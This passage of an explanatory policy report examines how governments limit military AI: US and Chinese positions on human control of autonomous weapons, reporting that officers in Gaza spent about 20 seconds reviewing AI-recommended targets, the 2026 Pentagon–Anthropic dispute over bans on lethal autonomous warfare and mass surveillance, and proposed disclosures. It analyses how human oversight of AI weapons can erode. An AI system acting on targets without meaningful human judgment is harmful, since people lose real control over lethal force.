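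The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control." The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American diplomats have explained that this means people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually. An officer who makes those decisions from a map would probably meet this standard.

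China has supported a ban in principle but defined the weapons it would cover very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started, free of human involvement throughout their operation, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover one that its operators could switch off.

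A state can keep a rule that a person must approve each strike and still let that person's review become cursory. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target recommended by an AI system before authorizing an attack. The Israeli military denied that the system selected targets and said analysts had to check each one independently. If the report was right, a person approved every strike but sometimes had too little time to judge whether the system was wrong.

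### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied the American military since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). These bans then conflicted with Hegseth's order that AI contracts allow any lawful use.

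The dispute then moved quickly:

- **February 24, 2026:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses."
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.
- **March 26:** Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked one of the department's two designations while the case continued.
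- **April 8:** An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other.
- **August:** Lin ruled that the first designation was unlawful.
- **September 25:** The Washington court upheld the second by two votes to one.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they concern separate letters. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation* explains that the department sent Anthropic two letters under different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

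Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond first. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with a company it called a threat.

The majority in Washington decided that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude. In its April order, the court had weighed the harm to Anthropic, which it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic said it disagreed with the September ruling and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds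 Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it very little in practice. It may have refused on principle, because it didn't want a contractor to set military policy. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government in that way. Or it may have wanted to keep the option of using Claude for those purposes. Its conduct so far fits both explanations.

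"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI system could combine such records to track millions of people, and much of that might be legal because Congress has never clearly forbidden it. The Pentagon itself writes many of the rules for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions under heavy pressure, and they are the only limits in this section that have passed a real test. But they no longer limited the Pentagon, which could buy from another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal and accepted use for all lawful purposes. The part OpenAI published barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood when it signed,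 so the department couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. The limit still depended on the government's rules, though, and Anthropic had wanted one that applied regardless of them.

The dispute also complicates supporters' hope that governments will enforce red lines by punishing developers that cross them. Here a government penalized a developer for refusing to drop two red lines. A court allowed part of the penalty to stand, and other companies will have noticed. A single developer's refusal can delay or embarrass a government, but limiting what governments do with AI probably requires either a law or the agreement of every capable supplier.

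### Disclosures that would settle the unclear cases

Governments could make several of these promises easier to judge without revealing how their weapons work.

The Shenzhen understanding would be the simplest to clarify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published one text in both languages stating which military actions need a human decision, outsiders could at least compare later conduct with it. If China refused to publish anything, that would suggest Bessent had overstated how much the two countries had agreed on.

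For nuclear weapons, each government could list the steps between a warning and a launch, and state which ones a person must carry out and which ones software may perform. Chatham House suggests that either country could share its assessment of particular AI systems and their risks, and let the other comment on it or correct it. A government could still give a false list, but one that left early warning off its list of human tasks would reveal something important, and officers who knew a list was false would have something specific to leak.

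Congress has required the Pentagon to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves. A public summary could show how many systems senior officials reviewed, rejected or exempted. Armies that use AI to suggest targets could publish how long officers typically spend on each suggestion and how often they reject one. If officers approve 99% of suggestions in a few seconds each, human control is a formality. A high approval rate after long reviews would be harder to interpret, because the software might be accurate.

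If the Pentagon published the terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its contracts with all its AI suppliers, the public could see whether Anthropic's limits had disappeared or other companies had obtained similar ones in different words. An independent inspector with access to the department's records could then report whether it had used any supplier's model for the two purposes it says it never intended.

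Britain and France could do more than either military power to show that they are keeping their limits, because they have less to hide. British police already publish some figures on their face-recognition vans. To show that they aren't conducting mass surveillance, both countries would also need to publish the criteria for putting people on a watchlist and accept a legal limit on how much of the country the cameras may cover. A similar disclosure from Iran would not change the assessment, since its police announced what they were doing.
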